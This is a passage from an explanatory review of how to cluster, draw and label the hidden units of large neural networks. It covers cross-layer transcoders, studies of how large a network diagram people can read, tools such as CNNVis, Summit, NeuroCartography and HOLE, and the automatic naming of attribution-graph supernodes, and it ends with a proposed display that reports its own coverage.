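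The researchers also propose a way to tell a sequence from a shared function. They argue that if an earlier layer writes in a direction nearly at right angles to the final feature, it must be computing a separate intermediate step. This seems too strong. Lindsey and colleagues found signs that MLP blocks often pass a feature on in a different direction without otherwise changing it, so a right angle could also result from a relay. Cutting the connection is a better test of whether the later layer needs the earlier one, but it would also disrupt a relay. Showing that the later layer computes something new also requires comparing what the two layers respond to.

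The evidence for real language models is indirect because nobody knows the true steps of their computation. In GPT-2, the cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones. Single-layer transcoders, which predict only their own layer, had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the contributions to the model's answer came from features in the first two layers with the cross-layer transcoder, but were spread over all layers with single-layer transcoders.

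The imbalance is not always so extreme. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a cross-layer transcoder for Qwen3-8B-Base, which has 36 layers. They allowed 360 active features per token, and the distribution across layers was learned during training. An equal division would give each layer ten. Most of layers 10 to 22 received between 12 and 14, probably because the middle layers are the hardest to predict. Layer 3 received 13.8, although it is easy to predict, and the last layer received only 0.9 because features from earlier layers supply part of its output. A shortage of features in the last layers therefore does not mean that little happens there.

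*Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) compares both types of transcoder as replacements for the MLP blocks in an image model and reports very similar accuracy. Only the cross-layer type assigns contributions to earlier layers, and accuracy alone cannot show whether those assignments are correct.

Features can also differ less from neurons than they seem to. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) finds that many features in six single-layer transcoders for Gemma 3 models are essentially single neurons. In late layers, these features alone matched the MLP's response to small changes almost exactly as well as the complete transcoder. A supernode made of such features would be close to an ordinary cluster of neurons, and an analyst could test its members for relays and duplicates by ablating them in the original model.

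## Why are deeper and wider networks harder to draw?

Watanabe wrote in October 2018 that clusters become harder to draw in a deeper and larger network because a cluster may contain units in layers that are far apart, and because the number of possible resolutions grows with the number of units. Watanabe did not test this on a large network, but one can calculate how much each problem grows.

A cluster is hard to place in a diagram when its units are in distant layers. A network diagram usually has one column per layer, ordered from inputs to outputs, so a cluster with units in layers 1 and 9 doesn't fit in any single column. An analyst can split the cluster into two blocks of the same colour, one in each column, or draw the cluster once and give up the columns.

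Drawing each cluster once keeps the diagram small but hides the order of the computation. Suppose cluster A has units in layers 1 and 3, and all of cluster B's units are in layer 2. A's units in layer 1 feed B, and B feeds A's units in layer 3. With one node per cluster, the diagram has an arrow from A to B and another from B to A. The two arrows look like a feedback loop, although information passes through the network only once.

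### Counting units, links and clusters

A fully connected network with $L$ hidden layers of $n$ units each has $Ln$ hidden units and $(L-1)n^2$ weights between hidden layers. The table compares a small network with a larger one.

| | 2 layers of 100 units | 10 layers of 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden units | 200 | 10,000 |
| Weights between hidden layers | 10,000 | 9,000,000 |
| Pairs of hidden units | 19,900 | 49,995,000 |
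| Mergers in the tree | 199 | 9,999 |

Most of the growth in weights comes from width. Going from two layers to ten multiplies the number of weights by 9, while going from 100 units per layer to 1,000 multiplies it by 100.

The tree offers one resolution for every number of clusters, so the larger network has 10,000 resolutions instead of 200. An analyst does not need to view them all. Watanabe drew only three for each network, and starting at four clusters and doubling each time gives six resolutions for the small network (4 to 128) and twelve for the large one (4 to 8,192). But the finest resolutions of the large network contain thousands of clusters, and the method does not indicate where to stop. Watanabe therefore called for an automatic way to select a few representative resolutions.

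Clustering removes the effect of width on the diagram but not that of depth. Suppose an analyst chooses 16 clusters, each with units in every layer, and draws one block per cluster in each layer. Two neighbouring layers then have at most 16 × 16 = 256 links between their blocks, whether each layer holds 100 units or 1,000.

| | 2 layers | 10 layers | 10 layers, with skip connections between all pairs |
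|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 32 | 160 | 160 |
| Possible links | 256 | 2,304 | 11,520 |
| Links per block | 8 | 14.4 | 72 |

Without skip connections, the number of links grows in proportion to the number of neighbouring pairs of layers, and ten layers have nine such pairs. With skip connections, it grows roughly with the square of the depth, because links can join any two layers, and ten layers form 45 pairs.

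These are upper limits, because a cluster may be missing from some layers. For the 36-layer Qwen2.5 model that Yu and colleagues divided into ten modules, a diagram would need 360 blocks if every module had neurons in every layer. Since the residual stream connects every pair of layers, the blocks could have 63,000 links between them.

Leaving out links weaker than a cut-off also reduces the number of lines, but the choice of cut-off strongly affects how the drawing looks. In the October 2018 paper, the cut-off was 0.6 for the digit network and 0.001 for the price network, so a reader could not tell from the density of the lines which network was more densely connected.

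The mappings themselves do not get harder to draw with depth. Each centroid in the digit experiment has 206 numbers, so 16 clusters need 3,296, whether the network has two hidden layers or ten.

Larger inputs and outputs make the mappings larger. A network that sorts colour photographs of 224 by 224 pixels into 1,000 classes has 150,528 inputs, so each centroid would have 151,528 numbers. The input numbers still form a picture that people can take in at a glance, but the 1,000 correlations with the classes don't.

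### Computation and screen space

A computer can compare many more units than a screen can show. Comparing every pair of 206-number profiles in the network with 10,000 hidden units takes about 10 billion multiplications, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds. The roughly 430,000 neurons that Shilov and colleagues searched form about 92 billion pairs, and a table with one four-byte number per pair would take up about 370 gigabytes. That is an obstacle, but a program can recalculate distances as needed instead of storing the whole table.

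A screen runs out of room much sooner. One with 3,840 by 2,160 pixels has 8.3 million pixels, too few to show the 9 million weights between the hidden layers of the larger network, even with one pixel per weight and no labels. The weights of the small network would fit into a square of 100 by 100 pixels. A tree with 10,000 units along the bottom would have to fit more than two of them into each column of pixels.

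A bigger screen helps with some tasks. In *Exploring the Limits of Complexity*, Yoghourdjian, Archambault and colleagues (2018) describe an experiment by Yost and North in which the display grew from 2 to 32 megapixels and showed 20 times as much data. People took three times as long, but their accuracy fell only from 95% to 92%. The tasks were fairly simple, such as searching and comparing, and Yoghourdjian's group warns that the result may not hold for questions about how things are connected.

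### How large a network can people read?

Readers of a cluster diagram often want to follow a path, for instance from the working-age population through two clusters to the number of single households. Yoghourdjian, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Scalability of Network Visualisation from a Cognitive Load Perspective*, measured how well people can follow paths in node-link diagrams, which draw nodes as dots and links as lines.

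Their 22 participants all had a background in computer science. Each saw 42 networks with 25 to 175 nodes and two, four or six links per node. They had to find the shortest path between two highlighted nodes and give the number of nodes on it, or answer "unsure". They could not zoom, filter or highlight anything.

| Links per node | Number of nodes from which more than half of the answers were wrong or "unsure" |
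|---|---|
| 2 | 100 |
| 4 | 75 |
| 6 | 50 |

With six links per node and at least 75 nodes, only about one answer in six was correct, which is what guessing would produce. Pupil size and most measures of brain activity rose with difficulty at first, then fell on the hardest networks. The researchers suspect that participants had given up. Response times also did not increase with size in the densest networks.

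By this standard, the cluster diagrams in the previous table are already difficult. The 160 blocks of the ten-layer network exceed the limit even if a cut-off leaves only two links per block. The 32 blocks of the two-layer network are few enough, but all 256 links would give eight links per block, more than in any network in the experiment. The comparison is only approximate because the experiment's networks had no layers and a few nodes with many links, and its layout algorithm did not arrange nodes in columns.

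The experiment also suggests why large diagrams are hard to read. The total number of line crossings predicted difficulty about as well as the number of nodes or links did, and much better than the length or straightness of the path participants were looking for. They apparently had to examine much of the network to find one path.

Fully linked layers produce a huge number of crossings. Take any two blocks in one column and any two in the next. Four lines join them, and exactly two of these cross. Two columns of $m$ blocks therefore have

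$$\binom{m}{2}^2=\left(\frac{m(m-1)}{2}\right)^2$$

crossings, and rearranging the blocks within a column does not change this number. For $m=16$ there are 14,400 crossings, and the nine gaps between ten layers have 129,600. One of the smallest networks in the experiment, with 25 nodes and 50 links, had 57. Removing links helps more than one might expect, because each crossing needs two lines. If an analyst kept a random tenth of the links, only about 1% of the crossings would remain.

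Few experiments have tested larger diagrams. In the 2018 survey, Yoghourdjian and colleagues reviewed 152 experiments with node-link diagrams and found that three quarters used at most 100 nodes and 200 links. Of the 24 experiments with more than 500 nodes, 20 tested interactive tools that show only part of the network at a time. Participants in one experiment with 900 nodes and 2,500 links made errors more than half the time. The largest networks had up to 113 million nodes, but participants only had to rate how similar the networks looked.

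### Replacing lines with grids

Layered networks can be drawn with small grids instead of lines. Bae and Watson (2025) tested one such design, the Quilt, in *Developing and Evaluating Quilts for the Depiction of Large Layered Graphs*, using experiments that date from 2011 or earlier. A Quilt has one grid for each pair of neighbouring layers, with a row for every node in one layer and a column for every node in the other. A mark in a cell shows a link between those two nodes. Neighbouring grids share a layer and form a staircase, which takes up about a quarter of the area of a single grid for the whole network.

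This design handles links that skip a layer poorly, and the same links make deep networks awkward to draw. Such a link has no cell of its own because no grid contains both of its ends. The original Quilts gave it the colour of its destination, and readers had to find the node with the matching colour.

In the first experiment, 18 students searched for paths from the first layer to the last in networks with 50, 100 or 200 nodes. Every valid path used at least one skip link. The students found a path within four minutes in 93% of the trials when colour alone marked the destination, and in 97% when a letter and a number did. They did best, at 98%, when a colour marked the layer and a number marked the node. Colours did worst in networks with many nodes, where readers have to tell apart many similar shades.

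The students were also faster and more successful in networks with more layers. They found a path in 94% of the trials with five layers, 97% with ten and 98% with fifteen. This does not show that adding layers makes a network easier to read, because the total number of nodes stayed the same and the layers therefore became narrower. The rules also accepted only paths of three links in the five-layer networks, but paths of three to thirteen links in the fifteen-layer ones.

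A second experiment compared the improved Quilts with node-link diagrams and with a single large grid that has the nodes on its diagonal. The table shows the average time to find a path.

| | All networks | Networks with 200 nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Quilt | 46.6 seconds | 55.4 seconds |
| Node-link diagram | 58.3 seconds | 71.1 seconds |
| Single grid | 71.2 seconds | 84.2 seconds |

The high success rates in the first experiment do not necessarily contradict the limit of 50 to 100 nodes that Yoghourdjian's group found, because the tasks were different. Bae and Watson's software highlighted each valid step and signalled when a path was complete, and any path that met the rules counted. Extra links therefore made the task easier, and the average time fell from 61 to 45 seconds when the density of links between neighbouring layers doubled. When the task is to find the shortest path, extra links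 mostly add paths to rule out.

Other questions don't require following paths. In *Comparative Evaluation of Bipartite, Node-Link, and Matrix-Based Network Representations*, Abdelaal, Schiele and colleagues (2022) asked 150 online participants to recognise the type of network, detect clusters and estimate how dense the links were in networks with about 500 nodes and up to 32 links per node. The participants used node-link diagrams, grids, or a layout that lists every node twice, on the left as a source and on the right as a target. Grids were the most reliable across the tasks, and the two-column layout was useful for showing the overall structure.

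For the ten-layer network with skip connections, a 160-by-160 grid could fit all 11,520 possible links between blocks without crossings. It could show which clusters are strongly connected, though following a path through several layers would be slow.

### Drawing data points instead of units

*HOLE* (Athreya and Rosen, 2025) avoids drawing the network. It runs a set of labelled samples, such as 200 photographs from ten classes, through a trained network and records the activations of one layer. Each photograph is then a point whose coordinates are the activations of that layer's units. HOLE groups the photographs rather than the units, which Watanabe's method groups.

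The software calculates the distance between every pair of photographs, by default as one minus their cosine similarity. It connects all pairs closer than a threshold, and photographs connected directly or through others form a group. As the threshold rises, groups merge until only one is left. The technique is the simplest form of persistent homology, a method from topology, but Athreya and Rosen acknowledge that the resulting tree is essentially that of single-linkage clustering, an older method that repeatedly merges the two groups whose nearest members are closest.

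HOLE draws the result in three ways. A flow diagram shows how the classes split into groups and how the groups merge. A scatter plot places the photographs on a plane and outlines the groups. A heatmap shows the distance between each pair of photographs as a coloured cell, with the tree of mergers alongside.

The heatmap reaches its limit first because its number of cells is the square of the number of photographs. It has 250,000 cells for 500 photographs and a million for 1,000. Athreya and Rosen found that parts of the heatmap become hidden beyond roughly 500 points, and they recommend approximating larger sets with smaller ones.

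The size of the network matters much less. A set of 200 photographs produces 19,900 distances whether the layer has 192 units or 1,408, because the calculation reduces all the activations to one distance per pair of photographs. A deeper network needs more drawings, one for each layer, but the individual drawings do not become more crowded.

The number of photographs, by contrast, affects both the drawings and the computing time. With 250 photographs from ten classes, an image model's last layer had 23 groups, and analysing all twelve layers took about 12 seconds. With 2,000 photographs from the same ten classes, the last layer had 464 groups, and the analysis took about 40 minutes. Most of the extra groups are very small, and the software can hide them in the flow diagram.

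Athreya and Rosen also write that the flow diagram and the scatter plot remain interpretable with 1,000 classes. This is their own judgement, and their test gives some reason to doubt it. They used 1,000 photographs, an average of one per class, and the last layer had 947 groups. Almost every photograph was therefore in a group of its own, so the diagrams had little structure to summarise.

The method is more informative with fewer classes. Athreya and Rosen calculated what share of the 200 photographs belonged to the largest group of their own class. The share was about 5% in the early and middle layers, so nearly every photograph was still in a group by itself. It rose to 77% in the second-to-last layer and 87% in the last. The drawings therefore show where in the network the classes separate, although the software chooses the threshold partly by how well the groups match the true classes.

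HOLE's drawings stay manageable because they leave out the hidden units and the links between them. Rotating a layer's coordinates would change the роles of individual units but leave every drawing the same. An analyst can use HOLE to find the layer where cats separate from dogs, but not the units that separate them, the parts of the image that activate those units, or the outputs they affect.

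## How can one choose what to show?

Any readable picture of a large network leaves out most of it. HOLE leaves out all the hidden units. An analyst who wants to show them has to decide how many clusters to draw, which units and links to omit, and what to call each cluster.

### How many clusters?

The silhouette score, one of the criteria on which Arora and colleagues compared clusterings, can also choose the number of clusters. For unit $i$, let $a_i$ be its average distance to the other units in its cluster, and $b_i$ its average distance to the units in the nearest other cluster. The unit's score is

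$$s_i=\frac{b_i-a_i}{\max(a_i,b_i)}$$

and the score of a clustering is the average over all units. The analyst calculates it at several resolutions and picks the highest.

Suppose eight hidden units have correlations of 0, 0.04, 0.16, 0.20, 0.80, 0.84, 0.96 and 1 with a network's only input. Two clusters of four units score 0.85, higher than the 0.75 for four pairs. The score rises with the gaps between clusters, but a reader may care about a narrow distinction. For example, a coarse cluster that correlates negatively with both 4s and 9s doesn't show how Watanabe's digit network distinguishes them.

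The score can also favour too many clusters for a reader to follow. In the capitals task, it was higher for ADAG's 64 clusters than for its 16. Because the score needs at least two clusters, it cannot show that there are none. For example, if many units have correlations spread evenly between 0 and 1, splitting them at 0.5 still gives a score of about 0.63.

One can also look for the resolution at which the clusters change least when the data change. The analyst draws random halves of the samples, recalculates the profiles from each half, clusters the units again, and counts how often pairs of units that shared a cluster still share one.

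This favours coarse resolutions, since a single cluster of all units never changes. It can also count against a small cluster that responds to rare inputs. If only 20 of 10,000 texts activate a cluster, a random half may contain about 6 to 14 of them, so the profiles of its units vary a lot.

Arbitrary clusters can be stable too. With 5,000 samples in each half, a correlation of 0.5 typically varies by only about 0.01. If the correlations are evenly spread, only about 1% of the units switch clusters between halves, even though there is no gap between the clusters.

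A statistical test can measure how strong the evidence is that a given number of clusters is too small. Watanabe and Suzuki (2019) developed such a test in *Goodness-of-fit Test for Latent Block Models* for tables whose rows and columns both fall into clusters, such as users' ratings of films. A table of profiles has the same form, with a row for each hidden unit and a column for each input or output.

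The test assumes that all entries in a block (the cells where one row cluster meets one column cluster) vary randomly around the same mean. It subtracts each block's mean and divides by its standard deviation. If the number of clusters is right, only noise remains. If it is too small, some pattern is left over, which raises the largest eigenvalue $\hat\lambda_1$ of $\hat Z^\top\hat Z$, where $\hat Z$ is the adjusted table. For $n$ rows and $p$ columns, the test statistic is

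$$T=\frac{\hat\lambda_1-a}{b},\qquad a=(\sqrt n+\sqrt p)^2,\qquad b=(\sqrt n+\sqrt p)\Big(\frac{1}{\sqrt n}+\frac{1}{\sqrt p}\Big)^{1/3}$$

For large tables of pure noise, $T$ follows the Tracy–Widom distribution and exceeds 0.98 in about 5% of cases. In a 100 by 100 table, the test rejects the proposed clusters if the largest eigenvalue exceeds about 411.

The analyst starts with one row cluster and one column cluster, then tries every combination that adds up to three, then four, and so on, stopping at the first one the test accepts. Finding four row clusters and three column clusters takes at most 21 tests. The search must start small because the test cannot detect when a proposed number is too large.

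Unlike the silhouette score, the test can accept a single cluster, and the analyst sets the risk of a false rejection in advance. But the test becomes more sensitive as the table grows. If the rows form two groups of equal size, then by random matrix theory the smallest difference in means that the test can reliably detect is about 0.2 standard deviations for a 100 by 100 table and 0.02 for a 10,000 by 10,000 table. In a large network, the test could therefore produce many clusters whose differences are too small to interest a reader.

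Watanabe and Suzuki also assume that the entries are independent once the clusters are known, and that no block is very small. Profiles violate the independence assumption because a unit's correlations with neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. As a result, the test may find too many clusters.

None of these methods depends on what the reader wants to know, so it makes sense to offer several resolutions. A tree such as Watanabe's allows this without redrawing everything. If a reader expands one of eight clusters into three, the picture has ten clusters, whereas expanding all eight this way would give 24.

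### What to leave out

*Towards Better Analysis of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2016) describes CNNVis, an early interactive tool for image networks that condenses layers, neurons and links. CNNVis divides the layers into groups and shows one representative layer from each, which the user can expand. It clusters the neurons in a layer by their average activation for each class of image, and shows the neurons closest to each cluster's centre. Users can drag a neuron to another cluster if they disagree with the algorithm.

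CNNVis averages the positive and negative weights between two clusters separately. If half the weights were 0.8 and the other half −0.8, a single average would be zero, and the strong connection would disappear from the drawing.

The tool then bundles links. It finds clusters in one layer that all have similarly strong links to the same set of clusters in the next, and draws these links through a small node between the layers. If three clusters all link to the same four, seven lines without crossings replace 12 lines that cross 18 times. This hides differences in strength within a bundle, up to a tolerance that the user sets. CNNVis also hides links with small weights unless the user asks for them.

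In one case study, an expert used CNNVis to examine a network with 20 convolutional layers and noticed that almost all the weights in one layer were positive. The layer's inputs were never negative, so most of its sums were positive and ReLU left them unchanged, which made the layer almost linear. The expert found the same pattern in several consecutive layers and concluded that some of them were redundant. The network's error rate was 14.77%, compared with 11.33% for one with ten convolutional layers. A drawing that discarded signs, as Watanabe's first ones did, could not have shown this pattern.

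The networks in these case studies had at most 4.22 million parameters. The evidence for the tool's usefulness is limited because the experts belonged to a team of six who had helped design it, and three of them were also co-authors.

*Summit* (Hohman, Park and colleagues, 2019) draws the most important channels for one class at a time in InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. For each photograph of a class, it records the channels in every layer, starting with the most active, until they account for 3% of the layer's total activation. It also records the five channels in the previous layer that contribute most to each channel.

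Summing these records over all photographs of the class gives a graph with a few thousand channels and a few hundred thousand links. Summit ranks the channels with a version of PageRank, an algorithm that gives a node a high score if other high-scoring nodes link strongly to it. Summit then draws the top channels in each layer until they account for 7.5% of the layer's score, so the channels it leaves out account for more than 90%.

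Summit's drawing for the tench, a fish, includes a channel that responds to hands holding fish. This is a useful clue that the network may rely on the people in the photographs. But Summit calculates influence from activations and weights, not by ablation, so the drawing does not show how much worse the network would do without that channel.

Summit draws each channel separately, even if several detect the same feature. *NeuroCartography* (Park, Das and colleagues, 2021) groups the same network's channels, which it calls neurons. It first forms rough groups of neurons that share many of the 200 images that activate each of them most. Within these groups, it then joins neurons that respond to the same parts of an image.

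To avoid comparing every pair, the tool gives each neuron a set of short random codes that are likely to match between similar neurons, and joins neurons that share a code. Computing time then grows in proportion to the number of neurons rather than its square. With the settings for the second step, two neurons have a 99% chance of matching on one image if their active areas overlap by 90%, and about a 1% chance if they overlap by 60%. However, a match on any one of up to 100 images is enough to join them. If matches on different images are independent, two neurons that overlap by only 60% on every image have about a 61% chance of being joined.

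NeuroCartography represents each group by at most ten neurons and calculates the group's importance for a class from them. Users can hide groups of low importance with a slider. A group of 50 neurons can therefore have the same importance score as a group of ten. Park and colleagues report that people in a large-scale evaluation found consistent meanings in the groups, so the evidence from users is broader than for CNNVis.

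*ConceptExplainer* (2022) points out that NeuroCartography's groups are specific to a layer, so no group can contain neurons from distant layers. NeuroCartography partly makes up for this with a separate map of all the neurons, which places two neurons close together if the same images tend to activate both.

A later tool, *iNNspector* (Spinner, Fürst and El-Assady, 2024), leaves more of the choice to the user. Developers can move between levels of detail, from a comparison of several models down to a single neuron. Its evaluation consisted of three use cases and a study of developers and data analysts. Such a study can show whether people find a tool useful, but not whether the parts they leave out matter to the network.

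For language models, researchers now often draw an attribution graph, which covers only one prompt. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) made such graphs for Gemma-2-2B and kept the most influential features up to a chosen share of the total influence. Keeping 70% of the influence left about 585 features per graph, and keeping 40% left about 40 to 80. The two sets of graphs mostly come from different prompts, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that most of the features in the larger graphs are needed only to get from 40% to 70%.

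### What to call each cluster

Park and colleagues wrote the labels in their main figure by hand. Grouping and naming the features in an attribution graph by hand can take a researcher one to two hours. Patel and colleagues used a language model, GPT-5 mini, to do this, which cost about five cents for a small graph and 60 cents for a large one.

The language model first describes each feature from five pieces of text that activate it and from the words it promotes or suppresses. It then receives the descriptions of the 50 most influential features, along with the prompt and the three most likely next words, and sorts the features into named supernodes. It goes through the remaining features in batches of 50, adding each one to an existing supernode, leaving it ungrouped, or occasionally creating a new supernode. In a final pass, it merges supernodes with the same meaning, moves misplaced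 features and removes supernodes that seem irrelevant.

Patel's group compared the result with 15 human-annotated graphs. In one test, a language model gets a supernode's description and must pick which of ten feature descriptions belongs to a member of that supernode. In the other, it must pick the five texts out of ten that activate the supernode's features.

| Supernodes | Features grouped | Correct feature | Correct texts |
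|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 33.7 | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| Automatic, top 100 features | 48.5 | 83.1% | 82.1% |
| Automatic, all features | 207.5 | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random groups | not given | 22.1% | 54.7% |

The automatic method's large advantage in the first test is partly due to the test's design. The language model formed its supernodes from the same feature descriptions that the test asks about, while human annotators may also have considered how features are connected. In both tests, the wrong answers come from ungrouped features. These may be easier to spot for the automatic method, which leaves a feature ungrouped when it seems unrelated to the prompt. The difference in the second test is small, and with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, the human supernodes did slightly better, at 72.0% compared with 70.9%.

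A test on 100 questions about capitals is more convincing. For 97 of them, the method produced a supernode for the intermediate step, such as Texas in the question about Dallas. Suppressing these supernodes lowered the probability of the correct answer and amplifying them raised it, which shows that their features affect the answer. The labels alone would prove little, because a language model could guess from the question that Texas matters.

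On about 200 additions, the same method produced 1,885 supernodes, but only 12 had names that describe a step in the calculation. About two thirds were named after symbols in the prompt, such as "plus sign", and most of the others after numbers in the output. Earlier research had found that language models add by combining a rough estimate of the sum with an exact calculation of its last digit. A reader would learn nothing about this from the labels. Yet the supernodes in a sample of 20 of these graphs scored 87% on the first test and 70% on the second, so a label can describe a supernode's members well without explaining what they do.

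The naming instructions can hide more, because they tell the language model to remove any supernode with no clear connection to the prompt or the likely answer. This makes the graph easier to read, but an unexpected connection may be the most important thing to show, since it can reveal that the model being explained relies on something irrelevant. A similar rule in an image tool might have removed the hands from the drawing for the tench.

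Labels also don't show the order of the computation. The method doesn't use the layer of each feature or the connections between features, so a supernode called "Texas" may combine several steps of a sequence.

The choice of units affects how much is left without a label. On the capitals questions, the method grouped 60.2% of the transcoder features into supernodes, but only 21.6% of the MLP neurons. Patel's group suggest that many neurons have no clear concept. The lower share may also reflect the larger number of neurons they kept, about 148 per graph compared with 45 features. The method grouped slightly more neurons than features, 32.1 compared with 26.8.

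Researchers also select which graphs to show before anyone reads a label. Patel and colleagues annotated graphs for 1,000 Wikipedia passages, had a language model rate how interesting they were, looked at the ten most promising, and presented two. In one, features for rivers are active after the words "the highway begins to follow the North", although the passage never mentions water. The model then continues with "Fork of the Flathead River". This may be a sign of planning, but two examples selected from 1,000 do not show how often it occurs.

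### A display that states what it omits

These results suggest showing only a few clusters, along with enough information to judge what is missing. For example, a network with ten layers of 1,000 hidden units might predict a country's electricity demand from the temperature, the hour and the day of the week. This network and all numbers in the display are invented.

| Cluster | Layers (number of units) | Inputs when most active | Predicted demand when most active | Typical change when ablated |
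|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold weather | 1–3 (410), 8 (35) | −12 to 4 °C | 38 to 55 GW | 5.8 GW |
| Hot weather | 1–2 (280) | 27 to 38 °C | 36 to 49 GW | 3.1 GW |
| Evening | 2–5 (520) | 17:00 to 21:00 | 33 to 55 GW | 3.9 GW |
| Weekend | 4 (120), 9 (35) | Saturday and Sunday | 24 to 41 GW | 2.6 GW |
| Not shown | 1–10 (8,600) | not described | not described | 4.4 GW |

The ranges come from the 10% of samples that activate each cluster most. A small histogram beside each range would show any gaps within it. The output ranges overlap because demand also depends on the other clusters. A separate grid could show the links between clusters, with positive and negative weights in different colours, as in CNNVis.

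The number of omitted units says little about their importance, so the display also needs a measure of coverage. Let $y^{(n)}$ be the network's prediction for sample $n$, $\bar y$ the average prediction, and $\tilde y^{(n)}$ the prediction when averages replace the activations of all the omitted units. The coverage is

$$R=1-\frac{\sum_n\big(y^{(n)}-\tilde y^{(n)}\big)^2}{\sum_n\big(y^{(n)}-\bar y\big)^2}$$

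Coverage is 1 if ablating the omitted units changes nothing, 0 if the remaining clusters do no better than always predicting the average, and negative if they do worse. If the standard deviation of the predictions is 8.3 GW, the change of 4.4 GW in the last row gives a coverage of 72%. The display would then show that four clusters with 14% of the hidden units account for 72% of the variation in the predictions. Random groups with the same number of units in each layer would provide a baseline.

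Coverage also helps the analyst choose the resolution. The analyst can add clusters or divide existing ones until coverage hardly rises or the picture becomes too crowded. Adding up the effects of the individual clusters would not give the coverage, because some clusters may duplicate each other.

The cluster names need a separate check. An analyst can write them using half of the samples and test them on the other half, with wrong answers drawn from the other clusters and the omitted units. A cluster whose name fails the test can stay in the display unnamed. The cold-weather cluster needs a further test because it has 35 units in layer 8. Ablating its units in layers 1 to 3 would show whether its later units depend on them.

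In a language model, example texts and likely next words would replace the numerical ranges. Coverage could be the share of prompts for which the model's top answer stays the same after the ablation. The analyst would have to measure it separately for each kind of prompt, since a display that covers questions about capitals may cover very little of how the model adds two numbers.
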